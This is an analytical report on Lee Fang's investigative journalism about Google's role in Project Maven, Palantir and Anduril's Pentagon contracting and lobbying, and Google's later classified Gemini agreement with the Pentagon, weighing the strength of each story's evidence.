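# Lee Fang's reporting on defense technology firms, the Pentagon and military AI

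## Who Lee Fang is and what he set out to report

Lee Fang is an American investigative journalist who writes about how companies and wealthy people use money to shape public policy. He reported for The Intercept, an online news outlet that covers national security closely, from February 2015 until the spring of 2023, and he now publishes on the newsletter platform Substack. Some of his work at The Intercept covered technology companies and their investors as they moved into military artificial intelligence (AI). He looked at how they won contracts from the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which since 2025 has also called itself the Department of War), and at the money and personal connections they used to influence defense policy.

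### From ThinkProgress to The Intercept

Fang started out as an investigative blogger at ThinkProgress, a liberal news site, where he worked from 2009 to 2011. He became known for stories about Charles and David Koch, the industrialists who financed conservative causes. His staff biography, The Intercept's *Lee Fang*, calls him the first to uncover the brothers' role in funding the tea party movement, but an employer's biography isn't enough to establish that. In 2012 he co-founded Republic Report, a blog about political corruption, and became a fellow at the Investigative Fund of the Nation Institute, a nonprofit that supports long investigations. In 2013 he published *The Machine*, a book about how the American right rebuilt its political organizations after Barack Obama's election in 2008.

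Fang's stories on military AI concern technology investors and a defense budget over which a few committees and officials have a great deal of say. He had reported on both subjects before. Type Investigations lists among his 2012 stories an investigation of Buck McKeon, then chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, whom Fang accused of cashing in political favors and failing to disclose conflicts of interest. In September 2014 he wrote for The Nation about venture capitalists who hoped to "disrupt" American schooling, a market the magazine put at $788.7 billion.

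When The Intercept (2015) announced Fang's hiring, his editor wrote that he would pay "special attention to the murky world of military and intelligence contracting". He started on 17 February 2015 in San Francisco, near the companies he would write about. In April 2023 he announced that he had left The Intercept the month before and would write mainly on Substack.

### Why the Pentagon went to Silicon Valley

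The Pentagon wanted AI that commercial companies had built for their own purposes, but many of them had little to do with the military. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who oversaw the Pentagon's first big AI project, joked about this at a 2017 conference. He said of Google, "They don't tell us what they have," and invited anyone from the company to whisper in his ear afterwards. Fang used the remark in his first story on the project, The Intercept's *Google Is Quietly Providing AI Technology for Drone Strike Targeting Project* (2018).

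The Obama administration responded by opening offices near the companies. In 2015 the Pentagon set up the Defense Innovation Unit in Mountain View, California, where Google has its headquarters, and the Department of Homeland Security opened a similar office in Menlo Park. The unit is meant to bring commercial technology firms into military contracting, including firms that have never sold to the government. Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril, has said he probably would not have started it without the unit's example, according to The Intercept's *Defense Tech Startup Founded by Trump's Most Prominent Silicon Valley Supporters Wins...*. The unit's role has since grown well beyond introducing firms to the military. Toh and Ayoub (2026), in *The Business of Military AI*, a report for the Brennan Center for Justice at New York University, note that it ran Replicator, a program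 to produce thousands of cheap, disposable drones and weapons, and that in January 2026 it helped launch a $100 million contest for technology to direct drone swarms.

The similarly named Defense Innovation Board is a panel of outside advisers that the Pentagon created in 2016. It makes recommendations but does not buy anything. Its first chairman was Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet. The board told the Pentagon that leading in AI mattered as much as nuclear weapons had in the 1940s, and it recommended an exchange programme with industry experts. Schmidt was therefore advising the Pentagon to adopt AI at about the time Google was competing to supply it. The Intercept (2018) described this as a close relationship between Google and the board, but did not report that Schmidt had any role in awarding a contract.

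The Pentagon set up the last of these, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, in 2018 to coordinate AI projects and spread them across the armed services, which had largely pursued their own projects until then.

### Project Maven

Most of Fang's stories on this subject touch on Project Maven, the programme that Shanahan oversaw. Robert Work, then deputy defense secretary, announced it in April 2017, officially named the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team. The military's roughly 1,100 drones collected enormous quantities of imagery for analysts to interpret. In its first phase, Maven used software to find and label the cars, buildings and people in those images so that analysts could turn quickly to the ones that mattered.

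A person still reviewed what the software picked out, and Google, one of the contractors, emphasised this. Its spokesperson told Bloomberg that the technology "flags images for human review" and was for non-offensive uses only. But the Pentagon also said that analysts had used Maven for drone strikes against the Islamic State only a little more than six months after announcing the programme. Both descriptions can be true, because software that only labels images still helps to choose targets if an analyst is using it for that purpose. Much of the later argument over Google's part in the project was about which description mattered.

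Google's employees protested, and the company let its contract expire in March 2019. The Center for Public Integrity's *The Pentagon tries to win hearts and minds in Silicon Valley* drew on internal Pentagon documents and interviews with senior officials. It portrayed a department shaken by the loss and lacking a plan to win engineers over.

Maven continued and grew. Toh and Ayoub report that it is now a "program of record", which means it has its own long-term place in the defense budget. It takes in phone locations, social media and radar data as well as video, and the military has used it to identify targets in Iraq, Syria and Yemen. The Pentagon plans to raise spending on Palantir's Maven Smart System, the software that gathers these sources in one place, to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029.

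### Palantir, Anduril and Founders Fund

Peter Thiel, a co-founder of the payments company PayPal, connects all three. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, he wondered whether the methods PayPal used to catch fraud could also find terrorists, and he recruited Alex Karp, a law school classmate, and others to start Palantir. Karp is now its chief executive and Thiel chairs its board. Palantir sells software that links databases a customer holds or can access, so users can search and analyze them together. Gotham, a version for military and intelligence customers, helps them identify targets and decide which forces and weapons to send.

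In 2025 the Army combined 75 Palantir contracts into one agreement worth up to $10 billion over ten years. That figure is the most the Army may spend, not a measure of what Palantir has been paid so far. Toh and Ayoub put the company's defense revenue for fiscal year 2025 at $903 million. Press coverage tends to lead with the contract ceiling, so the distinction matters throughout this subject.

Anduril is younger and makes hardware as well as software. Luckey, who had sold his virtual reality company Oculus to Facebook for more than $2 billion, founded it with several partners in 2017. Its core product is Lattice, a software platform that combines readings from cameras, drones and other sensors into a single picture and picks out people or objects of interest. The company first used Lattice in surveillance towers along the Mexican border, where it has now installed more than 300, and then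 moved into drones and munitions. Toh and Ayoub put its defense revenue in fiscal 2025 at $912 million, compared with $76 billion for Lockheed Martin, the largest defense contractor.

Founders Fund, Thiel's venture capital firm, buys stakes in young companies and profits if they grow in value. It was an early backer of Anduril. Trae Stephens, who had worked at Palantir before joining the fund, became Anduril's chairman.

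A funding round in 2026 valued Anduril at $60 billion, roughly 65 times its previous year's defense revenue. That valuation only makes sense if the Pentagon buys much more in the future, so Anduril's venture investors, unlike an ordinary supplier, have a stake in the Pentagon's purchasing rules as well as in any one sale. Anduril and Palantir both argue openly for changing those rules. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) describes a call by Palantir's Shyam Sankar for a "defense Reformation", and a 7,000-word document in which Anduril pressed for new purchasing policies. The companies may well be right that the Pentagon buys too slowly, but they would also profit if it bought faster.

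### What the public can see

A company can do military work without being named on the main contract. The Pentagon signs with a prime contractor, which then pays subcontractors for parts of the job. Someone who looks up the award finds the prime contractor. In Google's case, the prime contractor was ECS Federal, a technology staffing company in Northern Virginia, and Fang wrote that the arrangement obscured Google's role from the public. Subcontracting is common in government work and is not in itself a sign of wrongdoing, but an outsider may need a leak, or an admission by one of the parties, to learn who is doing the work.

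Spending on influence is easier to document than its effects. Lobbying firms must file disclosures that name the client, the sum it paid and the subjects they raised with officials. Anduril's filings for 2018, for example, show that it paid a firm called Invariant $290,000 to lobby on subjects including border security spending and military uses of AI. Nobody has to record what they said in a meeting or whether it changed anyone's mind.

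Campaign finance records list who gave, to whom and how much. But a reporter who searches only for a person's name will miss donations made through a company, such as Luckey's $100,000 for Donald Trump's first inauguration, which came from a business he had founded. The records also don't show motive. Luckey supported Trump in 2016, before Anduril existed, so a donation from him might be meant to help his business, to express his politics, or both.

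### The stories

The Intercept's main stories on the subject ran from November 2016 to July 2019.

- **28 November 2016.** The Intercept's *Peter Thiel Insider Picked to Oversee Donald Trump's Defense Department Transition* (2016) covers the appointment of Trae Stephens to help lead the incoming administration's work on the Pentagon.
- **6 March 2018.** Fang reports that Google has a Project Maven contract through ECS Federal, on the same day that the technology site Gizmodo breaks the news of Google's involvement.
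- **31 May 2018.** The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow Exponentially* (2018) compares what Google's sales staff wrote to each other with what executives told employees.
- **1 June 2018.** The Intercept reports that Google will not renew the contract, but has not ruled out other military AI work.
- **1 March 2019.** The Intercept (2019) reports that an unnamed company will take over Google's part of Maven and run some of it on Google's ordinary cloud servers.
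- **9 March 2019.** The Intercept reveals that Anduril is working on Maven, and sets out the company's lobbying, donations and hires.
- **23 July 2019.** The Intercept (2019) reports that Google's venture capital arm, Gradient Ventures, backs start-ups that sell AI to the Army and the police.

Fang wrote at least four of these, including the first Google story. Boing Boing's *Leaks show that Google expected its modest AI-for-drones business to expand exponentially* credits him with the story on the leaked emails, and another Boing Boing post credits him with the Anduril story. ArnoldIT's *Has Google Outfoxed Its Anti Military Staff?* (2019) names him as the writer of the piece on Gradient Ventures. The bylines of the other three are unconfirmed, so this report credits them to The Intercept.

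### Three kinds of evidence

The Google stories rest mainly on leaked company emails between executives and sales staff, and on a leaked internal timeline of the work. Little else was available. A year after the first reports, the Pentagon was still withholding its own records of Google's work, and The Intercept (2019) wrote that the public knew little beyond the outline. Leaked emails are good evidence of what people inside a company expected and worried about at the time, but weaker evidence of what happened afterwards, because a sales forecast can be wrong and readers see only the messages that someone chose to pass on.

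The evidence on Palantir, Anduril and Thiel's associates consists mostly of public records of lobbying, donations, appointments and job moves. Anyone can check these, which is an advantage over a leak. The records can show that a company paid a lobbyist and then won a contract, but not that it won the contract because it paid the lobbyist. A company with a good product may leave much the same records as one with good connections.

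The third kind is later reporting by Fang and work by others, such as Toh and Ayoub's analysis of a decade of contract data. It can show whether the pattern he described in a few cases held up as the sums grew.

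## What leaked documents showed about Google and Project Maven

Google employees were arguing about Project Maven before the press learned of the company's role. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer, drew attention to the work in an internal blog post, according to an account on the website of the AI Now Institute, a research group. Details also circulated on an internal mailing list in the week before the first news stories. Conger and Cameron's *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones* broke the news on Gizmodo on 6 March 2018, and The Intercept added the ECS Federal connection the same day. A Pentagon spokesperson told Gizmodo that Maven does not name its contractors or subcontractors.

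Google told Gizmodo that it was running a pilot project that gave the military access to TensorFlow, its free machine learning software, to help recognize objects in unclassified data. This description made it sound as if Google was providing software that anyone could already download.

A leaked internal timeline, which The Intercept quoted that May, describes a bigger effort. In October 2017 Lieutenant General Shanahan visited a Google lab and met 50 members of the team working on Maven. The following week Google Cloud staff went to Beale Air Force Base in California to meet the analysts who would use the software and would start testing it in June 2018. Google's engineers were refining the user interface with the military and considering "more challenging use-cases" than the detection, classification and limited tracking they had begun with. Google's statement left out how closely the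 company was working with the military, but the timeline doesn't contradict it, since engineers can build a custom product on free software and train it on unclassified pictures.

### The emails of September 2017

Diane Greene, who ran Google Cloud, told a staff meeting after the news broke that the contract was for "only" $9 million. On 31 May The Intercept published extracts from an email thread written the previous September, just after Google won the contract. The thread included Aileen Black and Scott Frohman of the defense sales team, Google Cloud's head scientist Fei-Fei Li, and communications staff.

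Black told the others that the deal was worth $25 million to $30 million in total, of which Google would get $15 million over 18 months. The sales team's figure for Google's share was two-thirds more than the one Greene gave staff. Greene may have meant an annual sum, since Google's share works out at $10 million a year, or only the money committed so far. These are guesses, because Google's spokesperson, Jane Hynes, declined to discuss the emails.

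The larger figure comes from Black's statement, "As the program grows expect spend is budgeted at 250 M per year." The Intercept took this to mean that Google expected its own revenue to reach $250 million a year, and repeated the claim in later stories. But "spend" could just as well mean the Pentagon's spending on the whole of Maven, and the budget records support that reading. Maven cost about $70 million in 2017, according to the Center for Public Integrity. Defense Daily reported that Congress gave it $221 million for fiscal 2020. *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2020), from the Office of the Secretary of Defense, records that the Pentagon then asked for $250.107 million for fiscal 2021. That money was for the entire programme, including all its contractors.

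So Black's number was probably a good forecast of Maven's budget, but it is weak evidence of Google's income. The story's main claim, that Google expected its drone business to grow to $250 million a year, is weaker than it looked in 2018. The emails still show that the sales team expected Maven to become much bigger than the first contract. Staff would not have guessed that from the word "only".

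They also valued the contract because it might lead to more government cloud work. Black called Maven "directly related" to a memo of 13 September about moving the Pentagon "aggressively to the cloud". The memo was not among the leaked messages. The Intercept inferred that it concerned the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure, or JEDI, a cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years, which the Pentagon had announced the day before. Bloomberg's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018) confirmed that Greene's division was pursuing JEDI. Black also wrote that the Pentagon was "really fast tracking" Google's cloud security certification, which she called "priceless". Suppliers need such approvals to win government cloud contracts.

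Google dropped out of the competition for JEDI, the cloud contract it had hoped to win, later in 2018. It lacked the required classification clearances and could not be sure the work would fit its new AI principles, according to Scientific American's *Antiwar Movement Spreads among Tech Workers*.

Much of the thread is about publicity. Li warned that the contract was "red meat to the media" and worried about stories that Google was secretly building AI weapons. Google Cloud had spent the year promoting "Democratizing AI", and she wanted colleagues to be "super careful to protect these very positive images". Black reported that the terms with ECS Federal allowed press releases only if both sides agreed, and that the Pentagon would not mention Google without its approval. But Black expected the news to come out anyway, perhaps through a public records request, and asked, "Wouldn't it be best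 to have it released on our terms?" Google announced nothing until Gizmodo's story six months later.

The discussion of secrecy is the strongest part of the leak because, unlike the figures, it needs no interpretation. Google's staff knew the work would be controversial and that their contract let them keep quiet about it. In reply, Hynes referred The Intercept to an earlier statement that Google's forthcoming AI principles would rule out the use of AI in weaponry. That did not address what the company had told its staff.

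However, these are extracts from one thread, and a salesperson describing a deal she has just helped to win has reason to make it sound important. The Intercept did not list Greene among the people on the thread, so the emails cannot show that she had Black's figures in mind when she spoke to staff. The Intercept later said that executives had been "caught misleading workers". The workers did get a misleading impression, but the emails don't show whether anyone meant to give them one.

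### Why Google let the contract lapse

Greene announced on Friday 1 June 2018, the morning after the emails appeared, that Google would not renew its Project Maven contract. The employees had already won most of what they wanted by then, so the timing does not prove that the leak forced the decision.

By 4 April more than 3,100 Google employees had signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai, the company's chief executive, to leave Maven and promise never to "build warfare technology", The New York Times (2018) reported. The following week Greene told a staff meeting that Google was drafting ethical principles and would take on no more work like Maven until it had them. She also apologized that Google had signed without any, according to sources cited by Fortune (2018). In mid-May, *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract* (Gray, 2018) relayed a Gizmodo report of resignations.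 The pause on follow-on work that Greene announced had lasted about seven weeks when the emails came out.

Accounts of Google's decision not to renew the contract also suggest that staff opposition influenced it. Wakabayashi and Shane (2018) wrote in *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees* that the company hoped to head off a rebellion. Greene cited the backlash when she told her division about the decision, according to the Gizmodo report summarized in Fox News' *Google set to end involvement in controversial Project Maven*.

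The letter eventually gathered over 4,000 signatures, roughly 5 per cent of full-time staff according to BNN Bloomberg (2018), but some of the protesters built the products that Google hoped to sell. Employees also objected to work on an "air gap", a security feature that isolates a customer's computers from outside networks and that sensitive government work can require. Google could have found other engineers to build it, but a company that competes for AI researchers would not want a dispute with its staff every time it bid for a defense contract.

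The press stories spread the dispute beyond Google, and more than 700 academics signed a letter of their own. The emails also made it harder for Google to keep calling Maven a minor experiment. The reporting and the protest are hard to separate, because Gizmodo's first story relied on people inside Google. Google would probably have made the same decision without the May story, though perhaps a little later.

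Google conceded less than many headlines suggested. It declined to comment for The Intercept's report that it might still take other military AI work. A week later, Greene (2018) confirmed this in *Incorporating Google’s AI Principles into Google Cloud*. She wrote that Google would not support AI for "weaponized systems" and would seek no further Maven contracts, but would finish the current one and keep working with the military on cybersecurity, health care and cloud computing. She described Maven as a "limited contract" for identifying objects in low-resolution drone footage, with saving lives as the "overarching intent".

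*How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on Maven, recounts that one member of the Maven team blamed Google's resistance for the deaths of ten Afghan civilians in an American drone strike during the withdrawal from Kabul. He argued that better software might have prevented the mistake. Nobody can test that claim. Maven played no part in the strike, and its early detections were wrong more than half the time. But if the software improves, refusing to supply it may also cause harm, a possibility the employees' letter barely addressed.

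### What came out in 2019

The Intercept reported on more emails about the project in February 2019. To train Maven's software to recognize objects such as buildings and vehicles from above, people first had to label many pictures by hand. In October 2017 Google sent satellite images, with instructions for labelling them, to CrowdFlower, a company later renamed Figure Eight. Figure Eight split such jobs into tiny tasks and offered them online to workers around the world. Sites of this kind pay as little as $1 an hour.

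The workers did not know they were working for Google or the military. Will Pleskow, an account executive at Figure Eight, confirmed this on the record, so the story does not depend on the leak alone. He said most customers choose to stay anonymous, and former workers agreed that this was normal. Google referred questions to Figure Eight, which did not respond.

Google doesn't seem to have set out to deceive these workers in particular, since it used the platform in the ordinary way. Sending the pictures to a public website also fits its claim to have worked with unclassified data. But the people labelling the images never had the chance to object to Maven, as Google's own engineers could once they found out about it. Juliet Schor, a sociologist at Boston College, told The Intercept that workers should have a right to know what they are working on, especially when it is morally or politically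 controversial.

The Intercept reported in March 2019 that another company would take over Google's part of Maven. It had obtained an email about the change written by Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs. The new company would use "off-the-shelf Google Cloud Platform", meaning rented computing power without Google's AI services. Walker did not name the company, say which parts of Maven it would run on Google's servers, or explain how Google would be paid, but he said that Google's internal ethics review had approved it as a vendor. Asked for comment, a spokesperson only quoted the email back.

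The Intercept said that Google "appeared to hedge", which was fair given what it knew. Later evidence suggests that the exit was even less complete than Walker's email implied. According to Kraus, Google's algorithms supported Maven's work in Afghanistan until the contract ended. Google kept its promise not to renew, but the Maven team kept using the algorithms, with another company maintaining them, until Apple bought that company in early 2020.

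The last of the Google stories, published in July 2019, covered investments by Gradient Ventures, a Google fund. The fund held a stake in Cogniac, whose software analyzed images from small battlefield drones for the US Army and border camera footage for a sheriff in Arizona. It had also invested in CAPE Productions, which sold software for flying police drones. CAPE said its system had contributed to 21 arrests in Chula Vista, California. Google employees told The Intercept that such investments appeared to bypass the company's promise to vet and disclose military and police uses of its AI.

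Internal emails included a promise that Gradient's companies could use "vast swaths of training data" that Google had accumulated, and that senior Google engineers would spend time working inside them. Google, responding in more detail than it had before, said that Gradient takes minority stakes of $1 million to $10 million and follows the AI principles when it invests. It added that the companies get routine access to publicly available data tools and that no Google engineer was then assigned to Cogniac. Cogniac's chief executive confirmed the investment but declined to comment further. CAPE did not reply.

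This is the weakest case of the series. The emails describe what Gradient offered every company in its portfolio, but they do not show that Cogniac or CAPE used Google's private data or engineers to build anything for the Army or the police. Owning a small stake in a start-up with one military customer is also much less direct involvement than building Maven. The story does establish that Google's ban on AI for weapons still allowed it to profit from military AI made by other companies.

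### Google's military work in 2025 and 2026

Google has since taken on far more military work than the protesters of 2018 objected to. It won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract in December 2022. In February 2025 it removed the pledge against weapons and surveillance from its AI principles, citing global competition for leadership in AI. That July, according to the Brennan Center, it and three other companies agreed to develop military uses of their AI models. By March 2026 the Pentagon's three million staff could use AI agents based on Gemini, Google's main family of models, on unclassified systems.

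The classified agreement followed on 28 April 2026. The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal* describes it as an extension of an existing contract that lets the military connect Gemini to its classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". The agreement adds that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and control. The government can ask Google to adjust the models' safety settings.

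Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, reads the terms as requiring Google to remove any safeguard that stops the government from doing something lawful (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). Other experts said the wording on surveillance and weapons imposes no enforceable duty on the Pentagon.

Quartz's *600 Google employees are urging CEO Sundar Pichai to block classified Pentagon* (2026) reported that more than 600 employees had sent Pichai a letter the day before Google confirmed the deal, asking him to refuse all classified AI work. They argued that this was the only way to be sure Google's AI would not contribute to such harms. The signatories included more than 20 directors and vice presidents. Their number had grown to about a thousand by early May, but Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the military.

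Google had advanced in the Pentagon's contest for voice-controlled drone swarms, but on 11 February it told the government that it was withdrawing. It cited a lack of resources, but internal records seen by Bloomberg showed that the withdrawal followed an ethics review, as Tom's Hardware also reported. The news came out more than two months later, on the day of the classified deal, which made the two look like a single decision. Together they suggest that Google will sell the military a general-purpose model but is reluctant to build a system for controlling weapons. The employees wanted Google to refuse all classified work, because the company cannot see what the military does with a general-purpose model on a classified network.

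The 2026 protest failed where the 2018 one had worked, partly because it was smaller, with about a quarter of the signatures. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs had weakened employees' position and that Google had shut down many of the mailing lists and the internal social network that staff once used to organize. By 2026 the Pentagon would also have lost little if one company refused, because it named eight companies in its classified-network agreements on 1 May, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). And when the AI company Anthropic rejected similar terms, the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk" and ordered contractors to stop using its products, a threat Google had not faced over Maven.

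Several employees have left over the military work and, unlike most of the sources for the 2018 stories, have spoken under their own names. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google's main AI lab, DeepMind, described his attempt to stop the deal. Sofia Liguori, an engineer at the same lab, resigned in October. She told Biddle that she objected to Google's contracts with both the American and Israeli militaries (*Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, 2026). Breese credits her with helping to force Google to back down on gagging former staff (*The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, 2026).

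Google told the BBC that it reviews all public-sector contracts through a consistent process that includes its AI principles, and that employees can raise concerns without fear of retaliation (王, 2026, *我为自己的工作感到羞耻*).

Former employees can describe how Google came to sign, but they can say much less about what happened next. In 2017, Google's engineers were building Maven's software alongside the analysts who would use it, so employees had information to leak. The military now runs Gemini on networks that Google cannot monitor, so evidence of how it uses the models will have to come from the Pentagon's side.

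## What public records showed about Palantir, Anduril and Peter Thiel's associates

Peter Thiel gave $1 million to a political committee supporting Donald Trump in 2016 and was Trump's best-known backer in Silicon Valley. About two weeks after the election, Trump appointed Trae Stephens, who worked at Thiel's Founders Fund, to help lead the Pentagon transition team. Stephens had earlier led Palantir teams seeking more military and intelligence business. The Intercept reported the appointment on 28 November 2016 and said Palantir was competing for a $3 billion Army contract to develop battlefield intelligence systems.

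The story drew on Stephens's official biography, Thiel's donation and Palantir's hiring of well-connected people such as Terry Paul, a retired Marine Corps brigadier general. It used no leaks about the appointment. It concluded that no outside lobbying could compare with having "a Palantir insider" shape the future of the department. But Stephens had already left Palantir for Founders Fund and had held the post for about a week, and the story did not identify any decision he had influenced. It did establish a conflict of interest, since a man with close ties to a company bidding for Pentagon work was helping to prepare the Pentagon's new leadership.

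### Palantir's lawsuit against the Army

Palantir wanted to supply part of the Distributed Common Ground System, the Army's main system for processing and sharing intelligence. In December 2015 the Army asked for bids to develop a new version. It planned to use a cost-plus contract, under which the government reimburses the contractor's costs and adds a fee. Palantir sold finished software at a fixed price and did not have the accounting procedures such a contract requires. After its complaint to the Government Accountability Office failed, Palantir sued in June 2016.

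Federal law requires an agency to find out whether a commercial product would meet its needs before it pays someone to develop a new one. In *Palantir USG, Inc. v. United States* (2016), Judge Marian Blank Horn of the Court of Federal Claims ruled on 31 October that the Army had not done this. The government argued that Palantir could have bid but chose not to. Horn called that "somewhat disingenuous", because an offer of finished software would have broken the Army's bidding terms. An Army paper from January 2015 had listed Palantir as a possible commercial supplier. Horn barred the Army from awarding the contract until it had complied with the law.

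Palantir's lawyer called the court's decision "a victory for taxpayers", according to Fortune's *Palantir Emerges Victorious From Federal Court Over U.S. Army* (2016). The decision gave the company a chance to compete but did not award it a contract. When an appeals court upheld the decision in 2018, Federal News Network explained that the Army had to consider commercial products seriously but still did not have to buy Palantir's. By then the Army had changed its plans and was updating the system in stages.

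The October ruling, which The Intercept mentioned only in passing, weakens the suggestion that Palantir was relying on political connections. Horn ruled eight days before the election, so Stephens's appointment cannot have helped. The government kept contesting the case under Trump, and Justia's *Palantir USG, Inc. v. United States* (2018) records that the appeals court rejected the government's arguments in September 2018. If Stephens's access had been worth as much as the story implied, dropping the appeal would have been an easy favour to Palantir.

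The $3 billion figure is also doubtful. Wilson (2016), in *Palantir Wins Challenge To $206M Army Deal*, put the disputed purchase at less than a tenth of that. The larger number may cover the whole system over many years, but The Intercept didn't explain the figure.

Stephens had another possible conflict of interest, which the story did not mention. Toward the end of 2016, Palmer Luckey called him about starting the defense company that became Anduril, according to Arena's *Trae Stephens on Rebuilding the American Arsenal*. Arena does not give an exact date, so the call may have come before or after the appointment. Either way, Stephens was discussing a business that would sell to the Pentagon at about the time he was helping to prepare its new leadership. That is more troubling than an old job at Palantir, though nothing in the record shows that he used the position to help Anduril.

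### Anduril's undisclosed work on Maven

Fang's March 2019 story on Anduril had better evidence, because it combined public records with documents The Intercept had seen. According to the documents, Anduril began work on Project Maven in 2018 and was also supporting the Pentagon's new Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. It was using Lattice, its sensor software, to build a virtual view of the front lines that soldiers could use to identify targets and direct unmanned vehicles. Anduril had finished the first phase of research, and there were initial plans to use the system in Afghanistan.

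The story called the contract a possible "boon" for Anduril, which was less than two years old, but did not say what it was worth. Engadget's *Palmer Luckey's firm wins Pentagon drone AI contract*, which picked up the story, also noted the lack of specifics. Neither Anduril nor the Pentagon responded to Fang's requests for comment.

The documents were most revealing when Fang compared them with a Washington Post column by Anduril founders Luckey and Stephens, which criticised Google for giving up Maven. They said they understood that technology workers wanted to help rather than harm, but argued that companies wanting peace should support the American military. The link in Luckey's *I published an OpEd on national security in the Washington Post* dates the column to 8 August 2018. Anduril was starting its own work on Maven at about that time, but the column did not mention it.

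Anduril's contract may have stopped Luckey and Stephens from mentioning it, since Google's had restricted publicity too. But they chose to write about Maven. Readers could have found out that they ran a defense company, but not that the company was working on the programme they were defending. This is the story's best finding because it doesn't depend on why Anduril won the contract.

### Lobbying and donations

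Anduril spent $290,000 on lobbying in 2018, up from $80,000 the year before, according to Privacy International's *The questions the new company vying for border dominance in the US*. Heather Podesta, a Democratic fundraiser with ties to Hillary Clinton, founded its lobbying firm, Invariant. Luckey, Anduril's founder, had given $10,000 in 2016 to a group that paid for a billboard calling Clinton "Too Big to Jail". That Anduril hired Podesta's firm despite this political divide suggests that the lobbying was a business decision.

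Much of Anduril's lobbying concerned the border. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Anduril Industries* lists the bills involved, including the homeland security budget for 2019 and the defense authorization act for fiscal 2020. Congress decides how much money a programme gets, while Pentagon officials usually choose the contractors, so this lobbying could have enlarged Anduril's market without affecting who won a particular contract.

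Luckey's own donations are harder to interpret, but they look like a mixture of business and conviction. He gave more than $670,000 to Republican congressional campaign funds over two years, on top of $100,000 for Trump's inauguration. Some of his money went to senior members of the committees that handle defense and appropriations, as one would expect of a contractor. But he also gave to Steve King, an Iowa congressman notorious for defending white supremacy, whom the story does not connect with defense spending.

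### The people Anduril hired

In November 2018 Anduril announced that Christian Brose would become its head of strategy. Brose had worked for Senator John McCain and had been staff director of the Senate Armed Services Committee, which oversees the defense budget. The story called him the company's "first major revolving-door hire". He would have known how the committee worked and whom to call, which is useful to any contractor. Aspen Security Forum's *From Acquisition to Adoption* (2025) lists him as Anduril's president and chief strategy officer, so the company evidently wanted him for more than his contacts.

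Matthew Steckman joined Anduril from Palantir in May 2018 and became head of corporate and government affairs. Fang drew attention to his part in the HBGary affair of 2011, when hackers published thousands of emails from HBGary Federal, a security contractor. The emails revealed a proposal by HBGary Federal, Palantir and another company to spy on trade unions, journalists and activists for the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby. One presentation proposed using malware to steal data from the targets' computers. While negotiating with the Chamber's lawyers, Steckman wrote that he and a colleague were "spearheading this from the Palantir side". Palantir briefly put him on leave after the emails came out.

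The 2016 story on Stephens had also covered the affair. It reported that Palantir and HBGary Federal denied acting on the plans and described them as part of a continuing discussion, but that Palantir's chief executive and board had approved the proposal. Fang's 2019 story called it a "plot" and left out the denial, though it disclosed that one of the intended targets, Glenn Greenwald, worked for The Intercept. The emails give reason to question Steckman's judgment, especially at a company that makes surveillance equipment, but they don't help explain how Anduril won its contracts.

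### Routes into policy

Fang also described several ways in which technology companies could put their views to the government. They involved very different amounts of access.

In 2018, Anduril submitted a paper on the national plan for AI. It drew officials' attention to China's "multibillion-dollar" investment in ambitious AI projects, start-ups and research. Fang described the paper as a submission to the "Defense Department's National AI Strategic Plan", but it answered an open request from a committee of the National Science and Technology Council, a White House body, for comments on a national AI research plan. Anyone could respond, so the paper shows only what Anduril wanted. NITRD, the federal office that handled the request, published 46 responses, including ones from Microsoft, OpenAI, the American Psychological Association and several private individuals.

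Will Hurd, a Republican congressman and former CIA officer whose Texas district lay on the Mexican border, gave Anduril much more direct help. He helped it find a landowner willing to host a test of its sensors, and later sponsored legislation to fund a virtual border wall that would probably have used them. Luckey gave him $2,700, but the story did not say whether this was before or after Hurd helped the company.

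Hurd also had a plausible policy reason to support Anduril, whether or not it had donated to him. He represented a border district, and the company's system appeared to be cheap and effective. He put the cost of a system like Anduril's at about $500,000 a mile, Quartz reported, which would come to just under $1 billion for the whole border. Other contractors had quoted more than $7.5 billion for similar projects. The low estimate came from a supporter of the project. A ten-week demonstration of the sensors reportedly led to the arrest of 55 people.

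The connection to Raj Shah, who had run the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, is weaker than Fang made it sound. Fang wrote that Luckey had said in an interview that he "worked closely" with the unit. In the transcript, Defense & Aerospace Report's *Anduril’s Luckey on His New Company, Defense Innovation* (2018), the interviewer said this about Luckey and Shah, and Luckey neither confirmed nor denied it. Luckey did credit Shah's example with encouraging him to start Anduril, but encouraging such companies was the unit's job, and Fang did not report in the story that Shah gave Anduril a contract.

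Eric Schmidt had better access than any of them because he advised the defense secretary as chairman of the Defense Innovation Board. According to a 2018 opinion column in the Press Herald, he also praised Maven in testimony to Congress and called for "closer collaboration" with industry. The Pentagon had good reason to want Google, one of the world's leading AI companies, for Maven even without Schmidt, though The Intercept treated his board seat as a link to the company. He is a useful comparison with Thiel's associates because he did not need Trump's election to gain a role in policy.

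### Luckey's case for Anduril

Luckey mainly objects to cost-plus contracts, which pay a company its costs plus a percentage and so give it little reason to keep those costs down. The company earns more by building custom parts, extending the schedule and testing more than it needs to. He told Defense & Aerospace Report that the iPhone "just wouldn't have worked" under such a contract, with the government setting the milestones. Fang's story wrongly described cost-plus as a "fixed price for expenses and profits", which is nearly the opposite of what it means.

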